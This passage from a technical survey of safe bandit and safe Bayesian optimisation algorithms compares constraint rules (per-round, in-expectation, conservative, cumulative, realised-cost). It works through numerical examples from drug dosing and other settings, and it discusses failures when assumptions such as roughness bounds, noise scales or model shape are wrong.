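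In simulations with 100 actions and 500 rounds, SGP-UCB's performance depended heavily on the size of the starting set. It did badly when the set was small and beat SafeOpt and StageOpt when it was large. StageOpt did comparatively well at sizes in between. When SGP-UCB skipped its first phase, its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, much like that of the stalled learner in the linear model. The simulations didn't use the theoretical value of $T'$, which would have been more than 73,000 rounds with their settings, including $\varepsilon=0.01$. Instead, the first phase ended when the safe set had stopped growing for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most.

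Monotonic costs make low regret possible without such a large starting set. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, let the reward have any smooth shape and require only the cost to rise with $s$. This would suit a drug combination whose toxicity rises with one drug's dose but whose benefit may rise or fall. Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, discards values of $x$ that can't be part of the best action and expands the safe set only where a better action may lie. Its average regret per round, measured against the best safe action overall, goes to zero.

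The proof doesn't assume a safety gap for the best action, but the learner needs to know two growth rates. For each unit increase in $s$, the reward may rise by at most $L_f$ and the cost must rise by at least $L'_g$. Suppose the learner's estimate of the cost is uncertain by 0.1. If $L'_g=0.5$, the learner may have to stop up to 0.2 short of the highest safe $s$, and with $L_f=2$ it loses at most 0.4 in reward. If the cost is nearly flat, with $L'_g=0.05$, the same uncertainty could keep the learner from approving any $s$ above zero. Losalka and Scarlett argue that such conditions are unavoidable in general.

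## Other forms of the safety rule

The learners described so far keep the expected cost of every action within the limit, which can permanently prevent them from trying some safe actions. Other rules limit the average cost or its running total. These rules let a learner try an action before it can show that the action is safe, and the exact formula determines how much risk the learner may take.

### Limiting the average over a random choice

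Suppose the learner draws its action in round $t$ at random from a policy $\pi_t$, which assigns a probability to each action. A constraint in expectation limits the cost averaged over this draw:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_t}[a\cdot x]\le b\quad\text{for every round } t .$$

Suppose a company's current notification strategy has a cost of 0.1, and the limit on average cost is 0.3. The company wants to try an unrelated strategy whose cost could be as high as 1. If it uses the new strategy with probability $p$, the average cost is at most $0.1(1-p)+p$, which is within the limit if $p\le0.2/0.9\approx0.22$. The company can therefore start testing in the first round, whereas the per-round constraint would make it impossible to learn about an unrelated strategy. Once the company learns from data that the new strategy's cost is at most $u$, the permitted probability rises to $0.2/(u-0.1)$, reaching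 1 when $u$ falls to 0.3.

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, turn this into an algorithm called OPB (optimistic pessimistic bandit). For each arm $i$, it calculates an upper bound $r_i^+$ on the reward and an upper bound $c_i^+$ on the cost. It then chooses the probabilities by solving

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i\pi_i r_i^+\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\pi_i c_i^+\le b .$$

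This is a linear program, and some optimal solution uses at most two arms, so the learner can compute it almost instantly. With $m$ limits, some optimal solution uses at most $m+1$ arms.

Suppose the current strategy earns 0.3 per round, and the new one earns 0.8 and has a true cost of 0.2. With OPB's error bars for 1,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, the learner needs 38 readings before its upper bound on the new strategy's cost drops below 1. Until then it chooses the new strategy with probability 0.22, so collecting the readings takes about 170 rounds. If the estimates are accurate, it uses the new strategy in roughly 380 of the 1,000 rounds and has a regret of about 310. Under the per-round constraint, the expected regret in the same situation was at least 475, and it would have kept growing at the same rate.

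The rule also permits risky actions after the learning is over. If the new strategy's true cost is 1, the best policy still uses it 22% of the time, because the mixture earns 0.41 per round, compared with 0.3 for the current strategy alone. Regret is now measured against this policy, so a learner that gave up the new strategy would incur regret.

In a later, extended paper, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that OPB's regret is of order

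$$\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{b-c_0}\right)\sqrt{KT}$$

for $K$ arms, up to logarithmic factors, where $r_0$ and $c_0$ are the reward and cost of the known safe arm. The 2020 version had $1/(b-c_0)$ as its factor, which ignored the quality of the safe arm. For a safe arm that earns 0.9 and is 0.2 below the limit, the new analysis multiplies the error bars on reward by 2, where the old one multiplied them by 11.

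The constants are still large. With four arms, a million rounds, $r_0=0.5$, a gap of 0.2 and $\delta=0.05$, the full bound is about 354,000. A learner that never left the safe arm would have regret of at most 500,000. The matching lower bound is only 64 for these numbers, so the theory leaves a wide range for the actual regret.

### OPLB and costs that are not linear

OPLB (optimistic pessimistic linear bandit) applies the same rule to the linear model. A policy's expected cost depends only on its average action, $\bar x_\pi=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[x]$, so the learner can estimate that cost as if the policy were a single action. It keeps the policies whose highest possible cost is within the limit and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward. As in LC-LUCB, the error bar on reward is wider than the one on cost.

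OPLB's regret bound doesn't require the actions to be star-convex, because the averages of any set of actions form a convex set. If the best policy isn't yet provably safe, the learner can mix it with the known safe action. The proof for LC-LUCB then applies almost unchanged, with one added term of order $\sqrt{dT}$ because the learner gets data on the action it draws and not on the average. The regret is again of order $d\sqrt T$, multiplied by the same factor as for OPB.

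However, OPLB is harder to compute than LC-LUCB. Pacchiano and colleagues note that its optimisation problem can be intractable even on finite star-convex sets, where LC-LUCB only has to compare endpoints.

Randomising also helps when costs are nonlinear, because a policy's expected cost is still linear in its probabilities. The machine in the previous section had a cost of 0.1 at setting 0, a limit of 0.5 and a second safe region that a cautious learner could never reach. If the machine's cost can't exceed 1, a learner under the expectation rule could immediately try the best setting with probability $0.4/0.9\approx0.44$, and setting 0 otherwise.

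Pacchiano and colleagues give an algorithm for such problems, OPNLB, which assumes that the reward and cost functions belong to known classes. Its regret depends on the eluder dimension of each class, which is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which accurate results for the earlier actions never determine the value of the next one. The dimension is small if a few tests determine the whole function, but it equals the number of actions if each action can have its own unrelated cost.

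### When actions change the situation

In a constrained Markov decision process, each action affects the state in which the learner chooses the next one. For example, a drone that accelerates now has less battery left for later. The learner plays a series of episodes with $H$ steps each, and a policy determines how it acts in every state. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) requires the expected total over each episode to meet a threshold. They argue that a limit on every step can be too strict, because a drone can tolerate high energy use for a moment but not an empty battery.

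OPLB always has a safe option because it knows the cost of the safe action exactly. This is harder to arrange with states, where a safe policy may not correspond to any single vector. Kitamura and colleagues first solve the problem for a bandit, in an algorithm called OPLB-SP. The learner knows a policy that is safe by a margin of at least $\xi$. In each round, it compares $\xi/2$ with its own error bar on that policy:

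1. If the error bar is larger than $\xi/2$, it plays the safe policy and collects data.
2. Otherwise, it plays the most promising policy that it can show to be safe. At least one exists, because the safe policy now passes the test.

Playing the safe policy reduces the error bar, so the first case can't occur often. Kitamura and colleagues prove that it occurs in at most about $d^2/\xi^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The total regret of OPLB-SP over $K$ rounds is of order $d^2/\xi^2+\sqrt{d^3K}/\xi$.

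OPSE-LCMDP, the version with states, uses one number to balance optimism about reward against pessimism about the constraint, and finds that number by binary search. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. An earlier algorithm for the same linear setting needed time of order $K^H$ and broke the constraint in some episodes. The regret of OPSE-LCMDP over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{d^5H^8K}/\xi$, plus a term that hardly grows with $K$.

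This result shows that safe learning is possible in large problems, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. With $d=5$, episodes of ten steps and $\xi=1$, it is about $559{,}000\sqrt K$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No learner can lose more than 10 per episode, so the bound is uninformative for the first three billion or so episodes.

### A minimum share of a baseline's total

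A company may care less about any particular round than about its total revenue. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, credit Wu and colleagues with a rule for this case, known as the conservative bandit, and Kazerouni and colleagues with its extension to linear rewards. If a baseline action earns $r_0$ per round, the learner must satisfy

$$\Pr\left(\sum_{s=1}^{t}\theta\cdot x_s\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,r_0\ \text{ for all } t\right)\ge1-\delta .$$

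With $r_0=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the learner's total reward must stay above 0.45 per round. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the learner's allowance, and a round that earns nothing uses up 0.45. After 100 baseline rounds, the allowance is 5, enough for 11 rounds in a row with no reward, and after a million baseline rounds it would be enough for 111,111.

The learner can meet the rule by checking the worst case before each choice. It plays the optimistic action if doing so would keep the total high enough for every parameter in the confidence set, and otherwise it plays the baseline. CLUCB, the algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, works this way, and its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. The method doesn't require actions to be related. A learner that has saved 0.45 can play an action it knows nothing about for one round, provided that rewards can't be negative.

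This works only if the allowance grows. Suppose the company instead caps the total expected loss against the baseline at 5, however long the run. The baseline earns exactly 0.5. A new strategy earns either 0.49 or 0.51 on average, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5, and the learner sees the new strategy's reward only when using it.

In the bad world, each use loses 0.01, so the learner can use the new strategy at most 500 times on average. Each reading adds $0.02^2/(2\times0.5^2)=0.0008$ to the relative entropy between the worlds, so the total is at most 0.4. Over a million rounds, the probability of using the new strategy more than half the time is at most 0.1% in the bad world. The two-world inequality then limits this probability to about 34% in the good world. The expected regret in the good world is therefore at least 3,300, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.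 No algorithm can have both a constant loss against the baseline and low regret in this problem.

Bandit feedback makes this impossible. If the company could observe the new strategy's results while using the baseline, it could watch for 62,500 rounds and then switch if their average was above 0.5. The regret in the good world would be about 625, and the expected loss in the bad world would be far below 5.

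### A minimum share in every round

Khezeli and Bitar require the expected reward $\theta\cdot x_t$ in each round to be at least $b$ with probability $1-\delta_t$, where $b$ is now a minimum slightly below the baseline's reward $r_0$. The user can choose values of $\delta_t$ with a small sum, which makes the guarantee hold for all rounds together. A learner that earns at least $(1-\alpha)r_0$ in every round also satisfies the conservative bandit rule, but the reverse isn't true.

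Their algorithm, SEGE (safe exploration and greedy exploitation), explores by mixing a safe action with a random one:

$$x_t=(1-\rho)\,x_{\text{safe}}+\rho\,u_t .$$

SEGE plays the action that looks best only if its lowest possible reward is at least the required minimum $b$ and the amount of testing in the least tested direction has kept up with $\sqrt t$. Otherwise, it mixes a safe action with a random one. The safe action is the baseline at first, and later the action with the highest guaranteed reward. The random action's share $\rho$ is small enough that even the worst random action can't pull the reward below $b$. In the paper's simulation, the baseline earns 2.24, $b$ is 80% of that, and $\rho$ is 0.224. SEGE's expected regret is at most of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

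In 250 simulated runs, SEGE never fell below the minimum. CLUCB fell below it early on, as its rule allows. SEGE's regret grew faster at first, then more slowly as the learner needed less exploration.

In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) present SCLTS, a Thompson sampling algorithm that spends only on the order of $\log T$ rounds near the baseline, whereas SEGE may need on the order of $\sqrt T$. This is possible because reward and safety are the same quantity in this setting. If the best action earns $\kappa$ more than the baseline, its reward is at least $\kappa+\alpha r_0$ above the minimum. The best action therefore always has a positive safety gap, while the best dose in a drug trial may not.

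SCLTS checks whether the data are good enough to recognise this. As in Safe-LUCB, the best action is certain to pass the safety test if two error bars fit into its gap. With $m$ as the amount of testing in the least tested direction, this is the case when

$$m\ \ge\ \left(\frac{2L\beta_t}{\kappa+\alpha r_0}\right)^2 .$$

The right-hand side grows only with $\log t$, and each mixture of the baseline with a random action adds a fixed amount to $m$ on average. SCLTS has regret of order $\sqrt T\log^{3/2}T$, and SCLUCB, an optimistic version, has regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

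The constants can matter more than the logarithm. The share of random exploration is proportional to $\alpha$, and the bound on the number of baseline rounds grows like $1/\alpha^4$. By a rough calculation, the condition above would keep SCLTS near the baseline for more than 30,000 rounds in one of the paper's examples, which has a baseline reward of 0.5, $\alpha=0.2$ and two dimensions. Moradipari and colleagues describe the learner moving to better actions within the 3,000 rounds they plot, so the simulation probably used a looser condition. In their comparison over 100 runs, SCLTS had lower and less variable regret than SEGE.

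The safety rule also extends to a baseline whose reward the learner doesn't know. The learner then compares the lowest possible reward of an action with the highest possible reward of the baseline. This multiplies the main term in the bound on baseline rounds by $(2-\alpha)^2$, which is less than 4.

Another variant applies the minimum to a quantity separate from the reward, with its own unknown parameter. The proof then assumes that the action with the highest reward does at least as well as the baseline on this quantity. A drug would violate that assumption if its most effective dose were more toxic than the standard dose.

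### Letting early breaches cancel out

A hospital that overloads a ward this week may be able to make up for it next week. In *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, the constraint applies to the running total. Let $w_t$ be the cost in round $t$ minus the limit. Then

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}w_t\right]\le0\quad\text{for every round }\tau .$$

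The learner may break this rule early on, and the theorem bounds by how much and for how long. If the learner is 0.1 over the limit in each of a hundred rounds and then 0.1 under it in each of the next hundred, the total is zero.

The algorithm keeps a record $Q_t$ of past excess and updates it after every round:

$$Q_{t+1}=\max(0,\ Q_t+w_t+\epsilon_t).$$

The learner picks the action that maximizes optimistic reward minus $(Q_t/\nu_t)\,w_t$, where $\nu_t$ grows like $\sqrt t$. While the excess $Q_t$ is small, the learner mostly pursues reward. With $\nu_t=10$ and $Q_t=5$, an action that is 0.4 over the limit has its score reduced by 0.2. At $Q_t=20$ the reduction is 0.8, and the learner will usually choose an action that exceeds the limit by less or not at all.

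The small extra term $\epsilon_t$ makes the learner aim slightly below the limit. For one constraint it is $\sqrt{6/t}$, so these terms add up to about $4.9\sqrt\tau$ after $\tau$ rounds. The average record grows more slowly, to at most about $3.3\sqrt\tau$ plus a constant. The real excess is at most the record minus the sum of these terms, so it must eventually fall to zero.

The learner doesn't need to know a safe action, but the user has to supply a number $s$ such that some policy stays below the limit by at least $s$. With one constraint, the bound on the total excess after $\tau$ rounds is

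$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{48}{s}\log\frac{16}{s}+\frac{24}{s^2}+\frac{30}{s}+8-\sqrt\tau\right).$$

The number of rounds until this reaches zero doesn't depend on the length of the run. For $s=0.5$ it is about 247,000, and for $s=0.2$ it is about 3.3 million. The regret is of order $(1/s+d)\sqrt\tau$, up to logarithmic factors.

Excess may end much sooner in practice. In a simulation based on hospital data, the algorithm assigned patients to wards under limits on capacity, fairness and nursing, and received a reward for each patient who wasn't readmitted within 30 days. In one run of 10,000 patients, the three kinds of excess ended after 32, 50 and 54 patients.

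The paper also reports lower regret than OPB in a test with four arms. Their costs were 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and the limit was 0.5. No arm's cost exceeded the limit, so the test doesn't show how well either algorithm handles unsafe arms.

The main algorithm also has an advantage over most safety-constrained learners because it is given the cost of every action in the current round before it chooses. A variant for linear costs does not need this information. Its excess also falls to zero, but the number of rounds this may take now grows with $\log^2T$.

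Knapsack bandits limit only the total used over the whole run. Each action uses up a random amount of a fixed budget, and the run ends when the budget is gone. With a budget of 300 for 1,000 rounds, the learner can use 1 per round for the first 300 rounds and then has to stop.

### Matching the rule to the harm

An average is a reasonable measure of harm when a good round makes up for a bad one. Revenue works like this, so a company can use the conservative bandit rule to protect its yearly income while it tests new prices. In a clinical trial, the same rule would let 11 patients receive a worthless treatment because 100 earlier patients received the standard one. Setting a minimum expected benefit for every patient avoids this, though each patient may still expect somewhat less than the standard treatment offers. A limit on lost benefit also doesn't replace a limit on toxicity.

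The constraint in expectation is fair in one sense, since patients with the same options face the same lottery. But a doctor who gives a patient the risky drug already knows the result of the draw, and the expected toxicity given that result may be far above the limit. The rule is easier to defend for notifications, where one annoying message does little harm.

A limit on expected cost fails completely if the risky action can destroy the system. Suppose the action has a cost of 1 and wrecks a machine every time. A learner that plays it with probability 0.22 has only an 8% chance of still having a working machine after ten rounds, even though it satisfied the constraint in every round. If the engineer raised the cost of a wreck to 1,000, the permitted probability would fall to 0.0002, or one attempt in 5,000 rounds on average. The learner would then find out almost nothing about an untested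 action that might be harmless.

Running totals suit resources that recover. Nurses can take time off after a busy week, and a drone can save energy after a climb. They don't suit permanent harm, such as a burnt-out power line. A budget is the better fit for users who leave an app for good.

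## What a safety guarantee leaves out

Most of the guarantees described so far, including that of Amani and colleagues, limit only the expected cost of each action, so individual outcomes can still exceed the limit often. In a drug trial where the best dose has an expected toxicity exactly at the limit, symmetric noise gives half of the patients who receive that dose a toxicity score above the limit, even though the learner satisfies the constraint in every round.

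### A limit on the cost that actually occurs

Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the realised cost, meaning the cost that actually occurs. In their model, a patient with features $X$ who receives dose $s$ has toxicity

$$C=g(s)\,\bigl(c(X)+\xi\bigr),$$

where $g$ is the known dose curve, $c(X)$ is the expected toxicity of a full dose and $\xi$ is noise. Because $g(s)$ multiplies the noise too, a higher dose makes the outcome less predictable as well as more toxic on average. Dragazis and Pacchiano give a similar example from robotics, where a faster movement leads to a wider range of possible positions.

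The learner must keep $\Pr(C\le b)\ge1-\delta$ in each round. Sub-Gaussian noise of scale $R$ exceeds a level $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2R^2)}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin for noise, and a dose meets the requirement if

$$g(s)\left(c(X)+R\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta}\right)\le b .$$

Suppose a full dose has an expected toxicity of 0.4 and noise of scale 0.1, the limit is 0.5, and $g(s)=s$. A rule that limits only expected toxicity permits the full dose because 0.4 is below 0.5, but with normal noise, about 16% of patients then have a toxicity above the limit. If the rule adds a noise margin, which is 0.30 at full dose for $\delta=0.01$, the highest permitted dose is $0.5/0.70\approx0.71$ of the full dose.

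This condition has to work for every noise distribution of scale 0.1, so it is stricter than normal noise requires. At a dose of 0.71, normal noise breaks the limit in only 0.12% of patients. A hospital that knew the noise was normal could give a dose of 0.79 and still keep the risk at 1%.

### Small risks over many rounds

The condition limits the risk in each round separately. A limit of 1% per round allows up to 10 expected breaches in 1,000 rounds. If the risk is 1% in every round and the rounds are independent, at least one breach is almost certain. The table shows what is lost by choosing a stricter $\delta$ in the same example.

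| Permitted risk per patient | Highest dose | Expected breaches permitted per 1,000 patients | Expected breaches with normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on realised cost | 1 | No limit | 159 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001% | 0.57 | 0.01 | Less than 0.001 |

To keep the total risk over 1,000 patients at 1%, the hospital would choose the last row. The dose falls slowly because the noise margin depends only on the square root of a logarithm. The hospital can therefore have a guarantee for the whole trial by lowering the dose from 0.71 to 0.57, but it has to choose $\delta$ based on the trial's length.

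### High-Probability Constrained UCB

The learner doesn't know $c(X)$, so Dragazis and Pacchiano combine the noise margin with the usual margin for estimation error. Their algorithm, High-Probability Constrained UCB, assumes that benefit and toxicity are linear in the patient's features. For each new patient, it works as follows:

1. Divide every past reading by $g(s)$ for the dose that produced it. This leaves $c(X)+\xi$, with the same amount of noise at every dose.
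2. Estimate the unknown parameters by least squares and build their confidence sets.
3. Find the highest full-dose toxicity that the confidence set allows for this patient.
4. Put that number in place of $c(X)$ in the condition above. If the optimistic estimate of the benefit is positive, give the highest dose that passes. Otherwise give no drug.

If the prior bounds imply that full-dose toxicity is at most 1, the first dose in the example is $0.5/1.30\approx0.38$.

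The confidence sets have their own failure probability $\delta'$, which the user chooses separately from $\delta$. If the sets contain the true parameters, every dose satisfies the condition, and only noise can cause a breach, with probability at most $\delta$ in each round.

The regret is of order $(1+K/b)\,d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the prior bound on full-dose benefit and toxicity. The regret bound doesn't depend on $\delta$ because the benchmark is a doctor who knows both parameters but must leave the same noise margin. In the example, lowering the dose from 1 to 0.71 reduces the benefit by 29%, and none of that loss counts as regret.

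Dragazis and Pacchiano compare their algorithm with a baseline that limits only the expected cost, using limits from 0.1 to 1.0. Their algorithm broke the limit in 0.02% of rounds at every setting, while the baseline broke it in 23.9% of rounds at the lowest limit and 13.2% at the highest. They don't state the noise level, the value of $\delta$ or the data behind these figures, so readers can't compare the 0.02% with the risk the algorithm was allowed. The baseline also pursues a different goal, and the comparison doesn't show how much reward their algorithm gives up to break the limit less often.

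The synthetic tests use random parameters and patients with 5 or 10 features, and run for 10,000 rounds with five random seeds. They compare the algorithm's regret with that of a variant that gives the cautious first dose in a random half of the rounds. The variant had similar regret and needed less computation, but it should fall behind over a much longer run because it never stops giving the cautious dose.

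Another test uses NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with the current as the dose, the voltage change as the reward and the temperature as the cost. A language model turns the records of the previous five time steps into 2,048 features. Dragazis and Pacchiano fit a linear model to about half of the data and treat the fitted parameters as the true ones. This makes the linear model correct by construction, so the test doesn't show whether the algorithm would keep a real battery below a temperature limit.

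### A wrong bound on the unknown function

Every guarantee of this kind needs some prior bound on the unknown costs. In the dose-raising example, the learner assumed that toxicity was at most twice the dose and started at 0.25. If toxicity is actually three times the dose, the first patient has an expected toxicity of 0.75, above the limit of 0.5. The learner could notice the mistake after overdosing four patients, because the average of their readings would be about five standard errors above anything its assumption allows.

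The problem is harder for costs that aren't linear. SafeOpt and related methods need an upper bound on the function's roughness, which mathematicians measure by its RKHS norm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens without a valid bound. They generated a random function, set a safety threshold and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times for each way of choosing the safety margin:

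| Safety margin | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Always two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| A valid formula with a roughness bound of 2.5, when the real value is 10 | 1,338 |
| The same formula with the real value | 0 |

The formula was set to allow failure in 1% of runs, or 100 runs. With the wrong bound, the learner failed 13 times as often. All three rows use the same function, so the exact rates would differ for other functions.

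The fixed margin in the first row is a common shortcut. Berkenkamp and colleagues used it in their quadrotor tests, and other groups have used three or four standard deviations. Fiedler and colleagues know of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that avoids such a shortcut. They tested a margin of two standard deviations on 100 random functions, with 10,000 data sets for each. On average, the function went outside its error bars somewhere in 27% of the data sets, but this rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The shortcut must therefore work almost always for some functions and fail very often for others, so success on one machine is weak evidence that it will work on another.

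A learner can't confirm that its roughness bound is high enough. The learner's readings can show that a function is rougher than assumed, but a function that looks smooth wherever it has been tested may change sharply elsewhere. Engineers can't easily supply the bound either. Fiedler and colleagues review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, which measures roughness, and find none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a bound.

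### Replacing the roughness bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which needs only a limit $L$ on the function's slope and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After a reading $y$ at $x$, it approves every $x'$ with

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is distance and $h$ is the safety threshold. With a reading of 0.5, $E=0.1$, $L=2$ and a threshold of 0, the learner can approve actions up to 0.2 away. If both limits are correct, this rule never approves an unsafe action, so the guarantee holds with certainty. The learner still uses a Gaussian process to choose among approved actions, but a bad model can only waste tests.

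Engineers are more likely to know a bound $L$ on how fast a quantity can change than a bound on its RKHS norm. But their value of $L$ can still be wrong, and normally distributed noise has no maximum size $E$. The learner can detect a mistake if two readings differ by more than $L\,d(x,x')+2E$, but only once it has tested the steep part of the function. Fiedler and colleagues also don't prove that LoSBO will find a good action, although it did better than the version of SafeOpt with valid margins on several classes of function.

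Other researchers estimate the roughness from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does so separately for different regions, so the learner can move faster where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety theorem for the resulting algorithm. Estimating the roughness leaves the user with one less number to guess, but some assumptions are still needed because no set of readings can rule out a sudden change in an untested region.

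Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, allow some unsafe actions. Their algorithm uses feedback on its earlier decisions to recalibrate its error bars. It keeps the share of unsafe actions below a chosen rate for any cost function, but that rate can't be zero. With a rate of 5%, the learner may take 50 unsafe actions in 1,000 rounds. The learner also needs one known safe action and, if its cost measurements are noisy, a bound on how often large errors occur. This would suit a simulation that sometimes crashes, but not a drone that a single crash would destroy.

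### Noise that is larger than assumed

If the noise in the dosing example has scale 0.2 instead of 0.1, a dose of 0.71 breaks the limit in about 6.5% of patients rather than 1%, and the confidence sets are too narrow. Checking the spread of the readings would soon reveal the error, since 100 readings determine the standard deviation to within about 7%. Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest replacing an unknown noise scale with an upper estimate from the data.

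Rare events are much harder to detect. If one patient in 1,000 has an extreme reaction, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 patients include no such case. A hospital could protect itself by assuming only that the noise in full-dose toxicity stays within an interval of length 1, which gives a scale of 0.5. In the example, that assumption would reduce the permitted dose from 0.71 to 0.26.

The algorithm of Dragazis and Pacchiano also requires the noise to shrink with the dose. Suppose a blood test has an error of 0.05 at every dose. At a tenth of the full dose, the learner divides the reading by 0.1, which raises the error to 0.5, five times the noise scale the learner assumed. Repeated tests at two different doses would reveal the problem.

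### When the model has the wrong shape

Suppose toxicity at dose $s$ is $1.6s^2$, but the learner assumes that it is proportional to the dose. At a dose of 0.25, the average toxicity is 0.1, so the learner estimates a slope of 0.4. After 64 patients at that dose, a margin of two standard errors allows slopes up to 0.5. With a toxicity limit of 0.5, the learner therefore approves the full dose of 1, where the real toxicity is 1.6, more than three times the limit. Testing more patients at 0.25 would narrow the margin but would not reveal that the assumption is wrong.

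The algorithm could detect the curve by comparing doses. At a dose of 0.125, the linear model predicts an average toxicity of 0.05, but the true average is 0.025. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, this difference would equal two standard errors with about 80 patients at each dose. But if toxicity is proportional to the dose up to 0.4 and then rises steeply, comparing lower doses cannot reveal the steep rise.

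*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) studies the same mistake for rewards. It proves that when some actions depart from the linear pattern, any algorithm with optimal regret on exactly linear rewards must have regret proportional to the number of rounds. It proposes testing for linearity, then either keeping the linear model or switching to an algorithm that estimates each action separately. Switching doesn't work under a per-round safety limit, because the limit prevents the learner from learning about unrelated actions.

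With a Gaussian process, the corresponding mistake is a wrong length scale. In the earlier example with a length scale of 0.2, one reading allowed the learner to approve actions up to 0.09 away. A learner that assumes 0.4 approves actions up to 0.18 away. If 0.2 is correct, an action 0.18 away has a 20% chance of being unsafe, instead of about 2%. Many users adjust the length scale as data arrive, but Fiedler and colleagues note that guarantees for doing this are only slowly emerging.

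### A parameter that changes over time

High-Probability Constrained UCB allows any sequence of patients, even one an adversary chooses, but the parameters that connect a patient's features to toxicity must stay the same.

In the dose-raising example, 576 patients at 0.25 were enough to approve a dose of 0.6. Suppose the slope then rises from 0.8 to 1.0, perhaps because a new batch is stronger, so the highest safe dose falls to 0.5. The learner still gives the next patient 0.6, and because it averages over all its data, it reduces the dose slowly. If every reading equals its expected value, the dose is still 0.54 after 100 more patients, and about 4,900 patients receive more than 0.5 before the margin covers the new slope.

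A separate check would reveal this change quickly, because the average toxicity of the first ten patients after the change would be nearly four standard errors above the old prediction. But least squares weights old and new readings equally, and SafeOpt and LoSBO never reclassify a safe action as unsafe. Gradual changes are also harder to distinguish from noise.

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) treats time as another input to the model. Older readings are then less informative about the present, so the learner has to confirm again that an action is safe. The user still has to know roughly how fast the system can change. The paper describes safe optimisation in changing systems as under-explored.

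### A starting action that is not safe

Many of the algorithms return to their known safe action whenever they are too uncertain to try anything else. If that action's expected cost is really 0.35 and the limit is 0.3, the learner breaks the constraint in each of those rounds. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the learner would need 16 readings for the average to be two standard errors above the limit. Harm that appears months later would not show up in these readings.

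Kim and colleagues describe experiments in which an unsafe action damages the equipment or stops a simulation, so the learner finds out that it broke the limit but not by how much. If it leaves these rounds out of its regression, it will underestimate the constrained quantity, because its data include only the rounds that stayed within the limit.

Dragazis and Pacchiano avoid this assumption because a dose of zero causes no toxicity in their model. Withholding a drug can still harm a patient, but that harm isn't part of the cost.

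### Abstaining when losses have no limit

Liaw and Plaut study a learner that either abstains or follows a policy that does well on one familiar input but may lose any amount on distant ones. They assume that the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. They also assume that the learner knows the noise scale, the number of rounds $T$ and the limit $L$ on how fast the policy's reward changes with distance.

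The learner needs to be careful from the first round. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the average distance of inputs from the familiar input is infinite, an algorithm that always follows the policy in round one can have infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms always follow the policy in round one because they begin by trying every action.

For inputs with $n$ features, their algorithm divides the space into cubes of width $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and applies the following rule:

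1. If the input is further than about $\ln T$ from the familiar one, abstain.
2. Otherwise, look up the average reward from earlier uses of the policy in the same cube. Add its error bar and $L\sqrt n\,w$, the most that rewards can vary within the cube.
3. If the total is below zero, abstain. Otherwise follow the policy and record the reward.

With one feature and 10,000 rounds, the trusted region extends 9.2 units in each direction and contains about 400 cubes. Inside the region, the learner optimistically follows the policy in each cube until the data show that doing so is harmful. With $L=1$, it can lose up to about 9.3 on each attempt. Over a million rounds, the region is wider and the learner can lose almost 14 on one attempt. The rule therefore limits each loss but doesn't prevent losses, and the limit grows with the length of the run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their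 model is irreparable over a long enough run.

The expected regret is at most of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\Pr(\|x\|\ge\ln T),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise scale and $\|x\|$ is the distance from the familiar input. The second term is the reward that the learner gives up by abstaining on distant inputs. Both terms eventually become small compared with $T$, but even with one feature and $L+\sigma^2=1$, ignoring constants, the first term is smaller than $T$ only after about 25 million rounds. A learner that always abstained would have regret of at most $T$.

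If the user sets $L$ too low, a single loss can be larger than intended. In the 10,000-round example, if the true value of $L$ is 5, an attempt at the edge of the region could lose 46. The learner might detect steep changes between neighbouring cubes, but only after following the policy there.

### Whether valid margins are too wide to use

A practitioner might object that margins built for the worst case allow the learner almost no actions, and there is good evidence for this. In the dose example, approving a dose with the standard confidence set took 144 patients, when the theoretical minimum was 13. Fiedler and colleagues report that the usual formulas for Gaussian processes are often too conservative to use, and give this as the reason for the shortcuts.

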